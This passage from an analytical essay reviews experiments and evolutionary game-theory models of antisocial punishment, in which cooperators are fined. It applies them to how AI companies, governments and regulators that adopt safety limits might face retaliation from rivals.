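The Haifa researchers sorted their students by whom they fined over the whole game. Only 3% to 5% fined cooperators and nobody else. Far more fined both high and low contributors, and their fines were larger the further someone's contribution was from their own. These players, whom the researchers call norm-keepers, gave about half of their tokens, so they are unlikely to be free riders taking revenge. Applying the same categories to the 16-city data, the researchers found that 55% of students in Athens fined both high and low contributors, compared with 10% in Boston. The title of Eriksson, Cownden and colleagues' *‘Altruistic’ and ‘antisocial’ punishers are one and the same* (2014) makes a similar claim.

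Conformity is a natural explanation, but it is unclear what these players want others to conform to. In the Prisoner's Dilemma experiment described earlier, antisocial punishment increased as cooperation became more common. If people were enforcing the majority's behaviour, it should have decreased. The norm-keepers may instead treat their own contribution as the proper one. *Punishment Strategies across Societies* also suggests a dislike of inequality, but that would explain only why the norm-keepers fined people who gave less than they did, since people who gave more were already earning less.

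Rivalry also predicts fines on both kinds of player, because when P is larger than K a fine on anyone improves the punisher's relative position. Sylwester and colleagues calculate that more than half of the students in Muscat, Athens, Samara and Riyadh fined both kinds at some point, and they treat this as a sign of competition within the group. An experimenter could separate rivalry from norm enforcement by raising the price of fines until K equalled P. Rivals would then stop fining, while people enforcing a norm should still pay something. The Haifa study used one price throughout, so it can't distinguish the two motives.

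Some fines on cooperators may be attempts to make them contribute more. *Understanding and Addressing Cultural Variation in Costly Antisocial Punishment* notes that the lowest contributor sometimes fined the second-lowest, apparently to make him give more while the punisher kept free riding. The fined player may conclude that he gave too little. In 12 of the 16 cities, receiving antisocial punishment was not negatively correlated with a player's later contributions.

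Group identity matters too, though the evidence comes mostly from games in which a third person judges how someone has divided money. In Papua New Guinea, punishers imposed the most antisocial punishment when the person dividing the money was from another social group and the recipient was from their own. A Japanese experiment, also with two groups, found very little antisocial punishment and no such effect.

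A study of Swiss army platoons may help explain the difference. Belonging to another platoon did not by itself attract antisocial punishment. Once the researchers made the platoons compete, soldiers aimed most of their punishment at the other platoon, including its cooperators as well as its free riders. This looks more like rivalry between groups than suspicion of strangers. It also makes strategic sense, because generous members strengthen the opposing group.

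Revenge is the easiest of these motives to identify, because experimenters can allow or prevent it by changing what players know. The partner-choice experiment comes close to isolating competition, and the price experiments show that rivalry explains only part of the behaviour. Resentment is the hardest to identify, because a generous person who has fined nobody may also be a competitor, a norm-breaker or an outsider, and no experiment described here has varied all of these in the same group of people.

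### What the motives would look like among companies and governments

Suppose an AI company stops selling its model for a dangerous use and a larger rival sets out to damage it. If the rival wants revenge, its attack should follow something the careful company did to it, such as reporting it to a regulator, and it should leave other careful companies alone. If the rival is resentful, it would attack even if the company had said nothing about anyone else's conduct. If the rival is competing to be chosen, it would attack the company's reputation shortly before a customer or government awarded a contract. These attacks might be hard to trace. Pleasant and Barclay expect people in real competitions to act indirectly, because openly punishing a do-gooder can make the punisher look bad.

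A company driven by rivalry would attack whenever it could do a lot of damage cheaply, whether or not its target had a safety policy. One that wanted conformity would also attack companies well below the industry's usual standard. A government suspicious of outsiders would treat a foreign company more harshly than a domestic one with the same policy. A government could also take revenge for a penalty on one of its companies by imposing a penalty of its own.

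The motive matters because an event passes the four-part test only if the harm was aimed at the target for its safety limit. Pure rivalry and hostility to foreigners don't meet this requirement, since the target would have been harmed even without the limit. Revenge meets it if a rival punishes a company for campaigning for a safety law, but not if the company is punished for reporting the rival's tax fraud.

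In the University of Guelph's *People Love to Hate on Do-Gooders, Especially at Work* (2018), Barclay extends his findings to workplaces and boardrooms. That is a reasonable guess, but his participants were individuals spending their own winnings. *Motivations behind Peer-to-Peer (Counter-)Punishment in Public Goods Games* (Kamei and Tabero, 2025) comes a little closer to organisations because some of its 336 students played in teams of three, while the others played alone. Each team chatted for a minute before each decision, then adopted the median of its members' three choices. Teams retaliated much as individuals did. Both retaliated about as strongly against those who had fined low contributors as against those who had fined high contributors. In the chat logs, retaliation was linked to emotion rather than calculation.

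Three students with a minute to talk differ greatly from a company or a ministry. The students share the cost of each fine equally and have no time to cool off. In a company, lawyers and directors may stop an angry executive. But he spends the shareholders' money, so the cost of punishing, K, may be close to zero for him even when it is large for the company. Rivalry and competition for contracts can also motivate an attack without anger, because market share and military advantage are worth having for their own sake. A calm, planned attack on a cautious company could therefore still be antisocial punishment. An official's furious statement is also weak evidence of motive, since he may have written it for voters.

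## Can punishing cooperators spread by selection?

In several evolutionary models, selection (the copying of successful players) favours fining cooperators, even though Felix pays K for each fine and may shrink his own share of the pot. This is because the fines can stop a competing strategy from becoming established, and they cost very little while that strategy is still rare.

### Why opting out seemed to solve the problem

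*Via Freedom to Coercion* (Hauert, Traulsen and colleagues, 2007) examines how the punishment of defectors could get started. Once everyone in a population punishes defectors, a newcomer who defects does badly. But the first punisher among defectors gives up some of his own payoff to punish all of them, so nobody copies him. In the paper's model, punishment can still get started if players are allowed to stay out of the game.

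The model repeatedly picks five of its 100 players at random and offers them a place in a public goods game. A contribution costs C = 1, the pot triples, and everyone who takes part gets an equal share. Loners stay out and get 1 regardless. Each participant gains 2 if all five contribute and nothing if all five defect. Contributors can also pay K = 0.3 to fine a defector P = 1. Players tend to copy those who earn more, but occasionally one tries a random strategy (a mutation).

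Without fines, the strategies replace one another in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. In a group of five, a contribution of 1 returns only 0.6 to the person who made it, so defectors earn more than cooperators and take over. Once nearly everyone defects, the guaranteed 1 that loners receive is more than the game returns, so loners take over. When most players are loners, the few who take part play in very small groups. In a group of two, a contribution of 1 returns 1.5 to the contributor, so cooperators come back.

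If contributors can fine defectors, punishers can enter at the same point as ordinary cooperators, because small groups contain few defectors to fine. After that, defectors can't return. Punishers dominated the population 72% of the time, compared with 14% for cooperators who didn't punish, 9% for loners and 5% for defectors. When participation was compulsory, defectors dominated essentially all the time. In Scientific American's *The Roots of Punishment*, Karl Sigmund, one of the researchers, compares the game to cops and robbers, with the robbers winning if the activity is compulsory and the cops winning if it is optional.

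Second-order free riders can still displace punishers by chance, after which defectors return and the cycle starts again. Stricter rules did not help. When punishers also fined loners, they dominated the population only 40% of the time, because the first punisher among loners had to pay to fine nearly everyone it met.

### What happens when anyone can punish

In the main version of that model, only contributors can impose fines, and only on defectors. *The Evolution of Antisocial Punishment in Optional Public Goods Games* (Rand and Nowak, 2011) drops both restrictions. Each player cooperates, defects or stays out as a loner, and has a fixed rule for whether to fine each of these three types. This gives 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 strategies. Loners and participants can fine each other.

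Suppose everyone is a loner who fines cooperators, with the same costs as before, and one player switches to cooperating. He lands in a group with four loners. He has nobody to play with, so he gets the loner's payoff of 1, but the four fine him a total of 4, leaving him with −3. Each of them pays 0.3 to do so and ends with 0.7. The other 95 loners pay nothing, so loners average about 0.99 and nobody copies the cooperator. Without the fines, he would have earned as much as the loners, and more once he met a second cooperator.

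Punishment protects the other strategies in the same way. Defectors normally lose out to loners, but not if they fine them. Cooperators normally lose out to defectors, but again not if they fine them. Whichever strategy is already common can defend itself against the one that would have replaced it, so punishment no longer favours cooperators in particular. Rand and Nowak calculated the average share of each type over 100,000 random combinations of costs and benefits:

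| | Nobody can punish | Cooperators can punish defectors | Anyone can punish anyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperators | 34% | 87% | 34% |
| Defectors | 18% | 6% | 30% |
| Loners | 48% | 8% | 37% |

When anyone could punish, cooperators made up less than half of the population on average in more than 98% of the combinations. Players were also worse off, because they paid for fines that did not increase cooperation. Everyone would gain if all agreed to stop, but anyone who then resumed fining newcomers would have the advantage.

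On average, about 40% of the population fined cooperators, and roughly four-fifths of those players were loners. Defectors have less need to fine cooperators, because cooperators would not replace them. The model therefore explains hostility from people outside a joint project better than it explains hostility from Felix, who draws on the pot himself. In Rand and Nowak's compulsory version, which had no loners, defectors who fined cooperators were always the most common type, but the model no longer reproduced the range of behaviour people show in experiments.

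The 34% figure also depends on how harsh the fines are. With C fixed at 1, P could be as high as 25 in the random combinations and averaged about 7.5. In the combinations where cooperators made up more than 65% of the population, P averaged 0.11. Cooperation can therefore do well in this model if contributions yield high returns and fines are very small.

### Do people who opt out punish contributors?

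Rand and Nowak tested two of the model's predictions online. The first is that many people who look like defectors in a compulsory game would rather stay out if they could. The second is that people who stay out when they can will fine high contributors more when they have to play.

In the first experiment, 124 people played in groups of four. Each had 40 cents, and the experimenters doubled whatever went into the pot. Of these people, 73 began with an optional first game, which they could leave for a guaranteed 50 cents, and about a third did. In a compulsory game with new partners, those who had left gave about 20 cents on average, compared with about 31 for those who had stayed. The other 51 people played only the compulsory game and gave similar amounts overall, so playing the optional game first does not seem to have changed how people behaved.

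The second experiment, with 196 people, added fines to the compulsory game. A player could pay 4 cents to take 12 from someone, or 8 cents to take 24, and decided in advance how much to fine each possible contribution. The quarter of players who had left the optional game spent significantly more than the others on fining people who gave all 40 cents, but not significantly more on fining people who gave nothing. They spent about 2.4 cents per target on fining people who gave at least as much as they did, which was twice what the other players spent.

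Both predictions held, but the fines may have a simpler explanation than evolved habits. Someone who wanted to stay out may resent having to play and blame the most enthusiastic participants. Rand and Nowak accept that their explanation is not the only possible one. Their experiment also didn't let anyone stay out of the game and fine the people in it, which is the behaviour the model depends on.

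Pancotto, Righi and Takács (2023), in *Voluntary play increases cooperation in the presence of punishment*, did allow this, in face-to-face sessions with 236 people in Italy. When people who had opted out of the game with fines later had to play, they gave about 24 of their 40 tokens, compared with 28 for the others. But they almost never fined high contributors. Low contributors who had chosen to take part imposed most of those fines.

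Only 38 people opted out of the Italian game, so the evidence on them is limited. Opting out was also less attractive than in the online experiments. It paid 40 tokens, which players could also keep by taking part and giving nothing, whereas online players who opted out got 10 cents more than they started with. The Italian option may have attracted people who mainly wanted to be left alone. Still, the Italian game is the closer test of the model, and it suggests that antisocial punishment comes more from defectors than from loners.

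### How many cooperators it takes

Powers, Taylor and Bryson (2012), in *Punishment can promote defection in group-structured populations*, left loners out and examined the effect of group size. Their model sorts a population at random into groups of n players, who play, punish and multiply according to how well they do. The groups then break up and new ones form. There are four types of player, and each has a fitness, which determines how fast it multiplies:

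- Cooperators who don't punish: 1 + B(x_c + x_p) − C − P·x_a
- Defectors who don't punish: 1 + B(x_c + x_p) − P·x_p
- Prosocial punishers: 1 + B(x_c + x_p) − C − K(x_d + x_a) − P·x_a
- Antisocial punishers: 1 + B(x_c + x_p) − K(x_c + x_p) − P·x_p

Here x_c, x_d, x_p and x_a are the shares of the four types in the group, in the order listed. Everyone starts from 1 and receives B times the share of players who contribute. Contributors lose C. Punishers lose K times the share of players they punish, and their targets lose P times the share of players who punish them.

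Now suppose the population contains only non-punishing cooperators and antisocial punishers, and let x be the cooperators' share of it. A player joins a group in which j of the other n − 1 members cooperate. If she cooperates too, the group has j + 1 cooperators and n − 1 − j punishers, so her fitness is

1 + B(j + 1)/n − C − P(n − 1 − j)/n.

If she is an antisocial punisher instead, only the other j members contribute. She pays to punish them and nobody punishes her, so her fitness is

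1 + Bj/n − Kj/n.

Because groups form at random, j averages (n − 1)x. Substituting this into both expressions and subtracting the punisher's fitness from the cooperator's gives

B/n − C − P(n − 1)(1 − x)/n + K(n − 1)x/n.

Cooperators increase when this is greater than zero. Multiplying by n and solving for x gives the share they need:

x > (Cn − B)/((n − 1)(P + K)) + P/(P + K).

Powers and colleagues set B = 0.9, C = 0.1, K = 0.1 and P = 0.5. The table shows the share each type of contributor would then need in order to increase. The last column comes from the same calculation with prosocial punishers in place of ordinary cooperators.

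| Group size | Cooperators against defectors, no punishment | Cooperators against antisocial punishers | Prosocial punishers against antisocial punishers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Any share | Any share | Any share |
| 4 | Any share | 56% | 36% |
| 8 | Any share | 81% | 49% |
| 20 | Cannot increase | 93% | 55% |

In a group of 4, a cooperator's own share of the benefit she creates is B/n = 0.225, which is more than the 0.1 she gives up. Without punishment, cooperation would therefore take over from any starting level. Against antisocial punishers, cooperation declines if fewer than 56% of the population cooperate, and it keeps declining unless something maintains a few cooperators. As groups become very large, this threshold approaches (C + P)/(P + K), which is 100% with these values.

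Punishers decline if they start below the threshold, which is 44% of the population in groups of 4, because they have many cooperators to fine and too few allies to do much damage. The model therefore explains how antisocial punishment can last once it is common, but not how it becomes common. Rand and Nowak's model offers one way for it to start. Loners have no cooperators among them to fine, so a rule of fining cooperators doesn't lower their payoffs and can spread by chance.

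Powers and colleagues also simulated all four types together, starting from equal numbers. When groups broke up after every generation, cooperation won in groups smaller than 9, the size at which B/n equals C. The limit is the same without any punishment, so the two kinds of punishment cancelled out. With antisocial punishment alone, cooperation won only in groups smaller than 7, and with prosocial punishment alone it reliably won in groups smaller than 14. Keeping groups together for longer helped prosocial punishers, but much less when antisocial punishers were present. With K at 0.1, antisocial punishment no longer affected the range of group sizes in which cooperation won once P fell below 0.4, so its effect depends on harsh fines, as it does in Rand and Nowak's model.

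The results for small groups are the most relevant to AI, because only a few companies build the most advanced systems. A large developer would suffer from a disaster along with everyone else, so its own share of the benefit from caution might exceed the cost. Caution could then spread without enforcement, and antisocial punishment could do harm by stopping that spread. But nobody has measured B, C, K and P for AI. The model also assumes that all punishers are equally strong, whereas one government may be able to harm a company more than all its rivals combined.

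### Assumptions that bring cooperation back

García and Traulsen (2012), in *Leaving the loners alone*, questioned whether loners should be able to punish, because players who have withdrawn from the game may have no way to reach those still in it. In their model, loners neither impose nor pay fines, but defectors can still fine cooperators. According to Podder, Righi and Pancotto (2021), in *Reputation and punishment sustain cooperation in the optional public goods game*, cooperators who punish defectors then prevail. The circle of strategies helps explain this result, since loners can no longer keep cooperators out and defectors can no longer keep loners out, so only cooperators can still defend their position.

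This works only if players rarely experiment. In *Punishment does not promote cooperation under exploration dynamics*, Hauser, Nowak and Rand let players try random strategies much more often, which keeps even unsuccessful strategies in the population. Cooperators then get punished as often as defectors, while loners escape punishment. As a result, punishment makes cooperation less successful, even when loners cannot punish.

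García and Traulsen's assumption doesn't fit AI well. A ministry that trains no models can still punish a developer by canceling a contract or restricting exports. It is also hard to be a loner when the danger is a large accident, because a loner gives up the benefits of the pot, but someone who builds no AI is still safer when others are careful. Hauert and colleagues make a similar point about the climate, which nobody can opt out of, and they expect widespread defection in such cases. The assumption fits better when a safety project benefits only its members, as when a group of companies share test results with one another. A company outside the group would be a true loner and might have little power over the members.

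Antisocial punishers may also lose out to second-order free riders, the defectors who leave the punishing to others. In *Second-order freeriding on antisocial punishment restores the effectiveness of prosocial punishment* (2017), players occupy fixed positions and interact only with their neighbours, and this free riding allows prosocial punishment to work again. Fixed positions also help cooperators directly. Perc, Jordan and colleagues explain in *Statistical physics of human cooperation* (2017) that cooperators form clusters, and those in the middle are safe from exploitation. AI companies have little of this protection, because the leading ones compete for the same customers and staff.

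Reputation may offer a better defence. *Emergence of responsible sanctions without second order free riders* (Hilbe and Traulsen, 2012) models pairs in which a donor can give up C to provide a recipient with B, and the recipient can then give up K to reduce the donor's payoff by P. Recipients may punish defectors, cooperators, everyone or nobody. Some donors are opportunists. If they know the recipient's reputation, they help only if the recipient punishes defectors but not cooperators. A recipient known for punishing cooperators therefore gets nothing from them.

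In large populations, punishing only defectors is advantageous if donors know the recipient's reputation with a probability greater than K/(K + B), which is 20% when K = 1 and B = 4. Above this level, cooperation spread and antisocial punishment stayed rare, even when the researchers assumed that everyone who imposed a fine would suffer retaliation. When nobody knew anyone's reputation, donors stopped helping. With no cooperators left to punish, a willingness to punish them had no disadvantage and became common by chance. The necessary probability is higher in larger groups.

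AI developers know one another, as the model requires, since there are few of them and journalists follow them closely. But the model also requires punishers to lose something they value when cooperation stops. A company that frightens a rival into dropping its safety tests loses the protection those tests provided, but it won't count that as a loss if it thinks the danger is imaginary. It may even welcome a reputation for attacking cautious companies, because the next one will hesitate to adopt a policy that could become an industry standard.

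Podder and colleagues added reputation to the optional game and still let anyone punish anyone. Cooperators always earned a good reputation, and they tested four norms for judging defectors and loners. Players could choose to cooperate only when the rest of their group had a good enough reputation, and otherwise to defect or stay out. Antisocial punishers have difficulty stopping such players, who don't cooperate among hostile strangers and so give the punishers no reason to fine them.

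Without punishment, cooperation rose from about 20% to 40% when defectors had a worse reputation than loners, but did not rise under the other three norms. When players could also punish, cooperation was high under every norm except the one that gave loners the worst reputation. Most players then punished nobody, a few punished defectors or loners, and almost nobody punished cooperators.

This model assumes that everyone sees every action correctly and judges it by the same norm. Outsiders can see whether an AI company delays a release, but often not how thoroughly it tested the product. They also disagree about what deserves a good reputation. A company that campaigns for safety rules may look responsible to people who fear an accident and self-serving to people who suspect regulatory capture, so the campaign can win it some customers and political allies and lose it others.

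## How does retaliation change when constrained actors cannot be driven out?

In the models described so far, each fine costs K, so the total cost of fining cooperators falls as they are driven out and reaches zero when none are left. Safety-constrained actors may be harder to drive out. A law can oblige a company to test its models whatever its rivals do, and no government can abolish another country's AI regulator. Persistence means that constrained actors keep a share of the population whatever retaliation they face. A company that survives by dropping its constraints doesn't count.

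### A cost that never ends

Suppose Ruth can never leave the game. Felix pays K whenever he fines her, while a defector who fines nobody (a silent defector) pays nothing. Both keep their tokens, draw the same share from the pot and suffer the same fines from prosocial punishers. So in the fitness equations of Powers and colleagues, subtracting the antisocial punisher's fitness from the silent defector's leaves a single term:

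K(x_c + x_p)

The gap between punishers and silent defectors is K times the share of the population that cooperates, so it closes only when no cooperators are left. It doesn't depend on P, so harsher fines don't narrow it.

The same model gives the speed at which punishers would decline. In each generation, the number of players of each type grows by a factor of 1 plus that type's fitness. If B = 0.9, K = 0.1, there are no prosocial punishers, and something outside the game holds cooperators at 30% of the population, silent defectors have a fitness of 1 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 1.27 and antisocial punishers have 1.27 − 0.1 × 0.3 = 1.24. The ratio of punishers to silent defectors then falls by about 1.3% each generation (2.24/2.27 ≈ 0.987) and halves in about 52 generations (ln 2 / ln(2.27/2.24)).

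| Cooperators' share | Silent defectors' advantage | Generations until the ratio halves |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | Never |
| 5% | 0.005 | 283 |
| 30% | 0.03 | 52 |
| 60% | 0.06 | 29 |

These figures are derived from the model, not taken from a published result, and they assume the population is one large group. In randomly formed groups of four, a punisher has only three possible targets, and with cooperators at 30% the ratio takes about 68 generations to halve.

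The nearest published evidence is a simulation in the same paper, in which Powers and colleagues put 500 players in a single group and let 1% switch strategy at random each generation. Cooperators almost vanished, but the random switching kept bringing a few back. If punishing had not lowered the punishers' payoffs, antisocial punishers and silent defectors should have ended up with about half the population each. Antisocial punishers settled at around 40%, so even a few cooperators put them at a disadvantage. They didn't disappear, because random switching also kept creating new punishers.

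The decline is slow. A generation here is one round in which players copy whoever is doing well, so if companies and ministries reconsider their policies about once a year, 52 generations would take about half a century. Cheaper fines slow it further. With K at 0.02 instead of 0.1 and cooperators at 30%, the ratio would take about 262 generations to halve.

### Cooperators who never switch

The closest published model of persistence, *Simple bots breed social punishment in humans* (Shen, He and colleagues, 2022), adds cooperators who never change their behaviour. Pairs of players play a Prisoner's Dilemma and can then fine each other, with K at 0.1 and P at 0.3. Some players are bots that always cooperate and always fine defectors. The "humans" in the title are simulated players who copy one another.

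In this model, as before, silent defectors earn more than antisocial punishers by K times the cooperating share of the population. The bots now give this gap a minimum, which is 0.033 when there is one bot for every two ordinary players.

With that many bots in a population where anyone could meet anyone, prosocial punishment took over among the ordinary players if B was more than about 4.3 times C and players only loosely copied those who earned more. When they almost always copied whoever earned more, defectors took over despite the bots. The cost gap helps explain this, because a permanent supply of cooperators puts antisocial punishers at a disadvantage against silent defectors but gives no one a reason to stop defecting.

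The bots were much more effective when players sometimes copied the majority, or when the bots held the best-connected positions in a network. On a grid where players met only their neighbours and B was 3.5 times C, prosocial punishers stayed below 10% of ordinary players even when half the population were bots. When players instead copied the majority 30% of the time, bots making up 40% of the population were enough for prosocial punishment to take over completely. In a network with a few highly connected players and B three times C, Shen and colleagues needed bots in only 2% of positions if the bots occupied the best-connected ones, compared with 25% if they were placed at random. If the network result carries over to AI, a persistent regulator of a large market would matter more than several persistent companies with few customers.

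The bots also had to punish to increase cooperation consistently. Bots that cooperated but fined nobody still helped in some networks, but on the grid they reduced cooperation when players copied successful neighbours. This is probably because defectors could keep profiting from cooperators that never left and never fined anyone.

### When silent defectors protect cooperators

The cost gap can also help cooperators who have no such guarantee of survival. In *Second-order freeriding on antisocial punishment restores the effectiveness of prosocial punishment*, Szolnoki and Perc placed players on a square grid where each interacted with four neighbours. Players could cooperate or defect, and either type could choose whether to punish the other.

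When the pot multiplied contributions by 3.8, cooperators survived in clusters without any punishment. Antisocial punishers survived only in a small range of cases, such as when a fine took 0.02 from the punisher and about 0.3 from the target.

At a multiplier of 3, cooperators needed punishment to survive. With only punishing cooperators and punishing defectors, cooperation died out at all values of K and P. Adding silent defectors could reverse that. In one run, with K at 0.36 and P at 0.8, cooperators almost vanished, but one small cluster of punishing cooperators happened to survive among silent defectors and then spread until it filled the grid.

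Silent defectors, who did not punish, formed a thin layer around the cluster of punishing cooperators and kept antisocial punishers away from it. Where the two kinds of defector met near cooperators, the silent ones advanced because the punishers lost some of their payoff by imposing fines. On the other side of the layer, the cooperators fined the silent defectors and advanced into them. To check this, the researchers planted two clusters of punishing cooperators among antisocial punishers. The small cluster with a protective layer grew, while the larger one without a layer shrank.

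This protection depends on punishers losing a lot when they punish. With K at 0.065 and P at 0.52, silent defectors no longer eliminated the antisocial punishers, and silent defectors, antisocial punishers and punishing cooperators displaced one another in an endless cycle. When punishers lost even less by imposing fines, antisocial punishers could take over completely. So antisocial punishment does real damage when punishers lose little relative to the fine they impose and cooperation needs support to survive.

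Two features of the model make it a poor guide to AI companies. The effect disappears if everyone interacts with everyone, which is closer to how the leading developers compete. The example also used a grid with 640,000 positions, and Szolnoki and Perc warn that in a small population the last cooperators would probably have died out by chance. With only a handful of leading developers, one bankruptcy or change of chief executive could remove the last cooperator.

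### Fewer punishers, but no more cooperation

Frequent random choices also keep cooperators in the population in the model by Hauser and colleagues. In the version where everyone had to take part, players could cooperate or defect and could fine cooperators, defectors, both or neither, which gave eight strategies. Selection worked against every kind of punishment. Neither the strategies that fined cooperators nor those that fined defectors ever exceeded the 50% share expected by chance.

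This did not help cooperation. When almost every choice is random, the average cooperator earns less than the average player by half the net cost of contributing. Allowing every kind of punishment does not change that shortfall, because the fines on cooperators and on defectors cancel out. Simulations with less randomness showed a similar pattern. Even if antisocial punishers become rarer, cooperators still have to compete with defectors who simply keep their money.

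Random switching brings back cooperators, but unlike a law that protects them, it also brings back their punishers. Something similar can happen in politics when an election brings in a minister who has never suffered the consequences of a trade dispute and is willing to start one. *How Withheld Punishment Sustains Anti-Democratic Behavior in an Evolutionary Game* reports a related result from simulations of finite populations, in which attacks on democratic institutions kept recurring only if strategies that had died out could return.

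### A punisher who plans ahead

Players in these models copy whatever has been working. A company's board can also estimate the future gains from an attack, which may give it reasons to retaliate that the models leave out.

Economists have studied a similar choice in predatory pricing, where a company cuts its prices and accepts losses in order to hurt a competitor. The definition in *Predatory pricing strategic theory and legal policy* covers price cuts that are profitable only because they eliminate, discipline or otherwise inhibit a current or potential rival. A punisher that cannot eliminate a constrained actor can still weaken that actor's limits or frighten others out of adopting them.

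Suppose a company has a legal duty to test its models, but the law doesn't specify for how long. Under pressure from a rival, it might cut its testing from eight weeks to two. It remains a constrained actor, but it contributes less to safety. A rival that thinks the danger is imaginary won't see the lost protection as a harm.

The attack can be profitable even if the target keeps all its limits. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, point out that a firm is better off competing against high-cost rivals than low-cost ones, so raising a rival's costs can be profitable even if the rival stays in the market. Lawsuits and demands for documents could raise a careful AI company's costs in this way. But a company that would do the same to any competitor is only competing, and its attack would fail the four-part test.

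Deterrence depends on whether other potential competitors are watching. *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1982) describes the sceptical view that predation is expensive and unlikely to drive a rival out. This view is usually examined through a puzzle by the economist Reinhard Selten. A chain store has branches in several towns, and a potential competitor in each town decides in turn whether to open a shop. Fighting a new shop costs the chain more than sharing the town with it. In the last town, the chain has no later competitors to deter, so it shares. Everyone can foresee this, so fighting in the second-last town would deter nobody either. By the same reasoning, the chain shares in every earlier town too.

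Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, add a little uncertainty about the chain store's payoffs. If there is even a small chance that the chain likes fighting, an ordinary chain has a reason to fight early so that later competitors stay unsure which kind they face. This works even if the first competitor stays open, as long as the others can see it suffer.

Punishing a target that cannot be driven out can therefore still deter others. If one country's AI regulator survives years of trade penalties, governments still drafting their own rules will notice the penalties as well as the survival. The incentive to retaliate weakens as fewer governments remain undecided, just as the chain has less reason to fight in the last few towns. It also weakens if the target visibly prospers.

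This kind of planned retaliation won't always be antisocial punishment. A punisher who can reasonably expect to get the money back is making an investment, like the company in the first section that lobbies against an expensive law. So where constrained actors are secure, much of the remaining retaliation may be planned in this way, and the four-part test would exclude much of it.

### Sharing the bill

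A campaign that is too expensive for one company may be worthwhile for several. Suppose a state senator in a safe seat has written a law requiring outside tests of powerful AI models. Five developers can't unseat her or repeal the law, but a campaign of attacks on her would scare legislators in other states out of copying it. The campaign costs $50 million, and each developer would save $20 million by avoiding similar laws elsewhere. A developer acting alone would lose $30 million, but if all five split the bill, each pays $10 million and ends up $10 million ahead.

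| Developers paying | Each payer's cost | Each payer's net result | Net result for each developer that doesn't pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $10 million | +$10 million | n/a |
| 4 | $12.5 million | +$7.5 million | +$20 million |
| 3 | $16.7 million | +$3.3 million | +$20 million |
| 2 | $25 million | −$5 million | +$20 million |
| 1 | $50 million | −$30 million | +$20 million |

Each developer would rather let the others pay for the campaign. If four or all five have agreed to share the cost, one can drop out and the campaign will still be worthwhile for the rest. If only three have agreed, none can drop out and still benefit, because the remaining two would lose money and cancel the campaign. If nobody has agreed, nobody wants to go first. Funding the campaign is therefore itself a public goods problem, and the developers that hold back are second-order free riders.

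A fund can solve this by penalising people who don't pay into it. *The evolution of punishing institutions* (Salahshour, 2020) models cooperators who can pay into a fund that fines defectors, and defectors who can pay into one that fines cooperators. The antisocial fund took over when the pot gave low returns and the fund's fines did a lot of damage relative to what it spent. But it also had to fine defectors who hadn't paid in. If it spent too little of its money on this, nobody supported it for long, and if it spent nearly all of it, the fund also failed. The five developers would need something similar, such as a trade association that members value and that expels those who don't contribute.

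A fund for punishing cooperators can reduce cooperation even if it never becomes popular. In *Evolution of coordinated punishment to enforce cooperation from an unbiased strategy space*, García and Traulsen (2019) simulated players who could support a fund that punished defectors, one that punished cooperators, both or neither. When players couldn't see which funds existed before deciding whether to cooperate, supporters of the antisocial fund appeared only briefly. Yet allowing that fund lowered cooperation by about 6 percentage points, because its supporters helped to displace cooperators before other players replaced them.

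The antisocial fund couldn't get started when players could see the funds in advance. About 23% of players then supported the fund against defectors, and the rest cooperated only when their group had that fund, so players cooperated in 73% of games. A lone supporter of the antisocial fund would save a contribution of 1 by defecting but be fined 1.5. García and Traulsen compare this to a volunteer's dilemma, in which a few people have to do a job that everyone would rather leave to others. The five developers are in much the same position when they argue about which three will pay.

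Punishers who pool their money in a standing fund keep paying even when there is nobody to fine, whereas individual punishers then pay nothing, as *Phase diagrams for the spatial public goods game with pool-punishment* (2011) notes about funds that punish defectors. This is normally a disadvantage of funds, but it shrinks if the targets never leave, because individual punishers then have to keep paying too. A campaign group with a permanent staff is therefore better suited to fighting a permanent regulator than a company that pays for each attack separately.

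### What could hold constrained actors in place

In the calculation with cooperators at 30%, something outside the game keeps them there. Outside the model it could be any of these:

- **Law.** A company that has to test its models can't give up testing because a rival attacks it. A regulator with a legal mandate doesn't need to make a profit at all.
- **Loyal customers.** Hospitals and banks may keep buying from a careful company because their own insurers or auditors expect it.
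- **Public funding.** A government institute that tests AI models can carry on without matching the income of the companies it tests.

This kind of support can be expensive. Using the values of Powers and colleagues again, including C = 0.1 and P = 0.5, suppose cooperators make up 30% of the population and the rest is split evenly between antisocial punishers and silent defectors. A cooperator's fitness is then 0.995, compared with 1.27 for a silent defector. Cooperating accounts for 0.1 of the difference, and fines account for the other 0.175. When the ratio of punishers to silent defectors has halved, fines still reduce a cooperator's fitness by about 0.117. Customers or taxpayers have to make up that shortfall, or the law has to force the cooperators to bear it.

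A punisher who plans ahead will therefore attack the support that keeps a constrained actor in place. Legislatures can repeal laws, a rival can offer loyal customers a large discount, and a minister can cut an institute's budget. Persistence protects cooperators only while their opponents believe it will last, so if any of these moves seems likely to succeed, opponents again have a reason to punish the constrained actor, because they might drive it out.

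Retaliation can also return while the support holds. Powers and colleagues note that selection can favour either kind of punishment if its effects benefit the punisher more than others in the group, and they suggest higher status as one such benefit. With cooperators at 30%, an antisocial punisher needs a private gain of only a little more than 0.03, about 2% of a silent defector's fitness, to do better than the silent defector. A contract or a little extra support from voters could be worth that much. Someone else may also pay for the punishment, as when an official uses taxpayers' money to attack a foreign regulator, and then the punisher may be no worse off than a silent defector even without a private gain.

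## How do people in simulated AI races and AI agents treat cautious players?

People in a simulated technology race were more likely to choose the safe option when their rival had just chosen it, but they could not fine a cautious rival. When they could fine other players, some language models fined the generous ones more, though this pattern changed with the model's size and the wording of its instructions.

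### A race without fines

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online and matched them in pairs. The task was completed by 340 people. Each player represented a company racing another for "technological supremacy" (the instructions did not mention AI). In every round, both players simultaneously chose Safe or Unsafe development. A Safe choice moved a player forward by 1 step and an Unsafe choice by 1.5. Two Safe players earned 1 unit each, and two Unsafe players earned 2 each. If their choices differed, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. When the race ended, the player who had moved furthest won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

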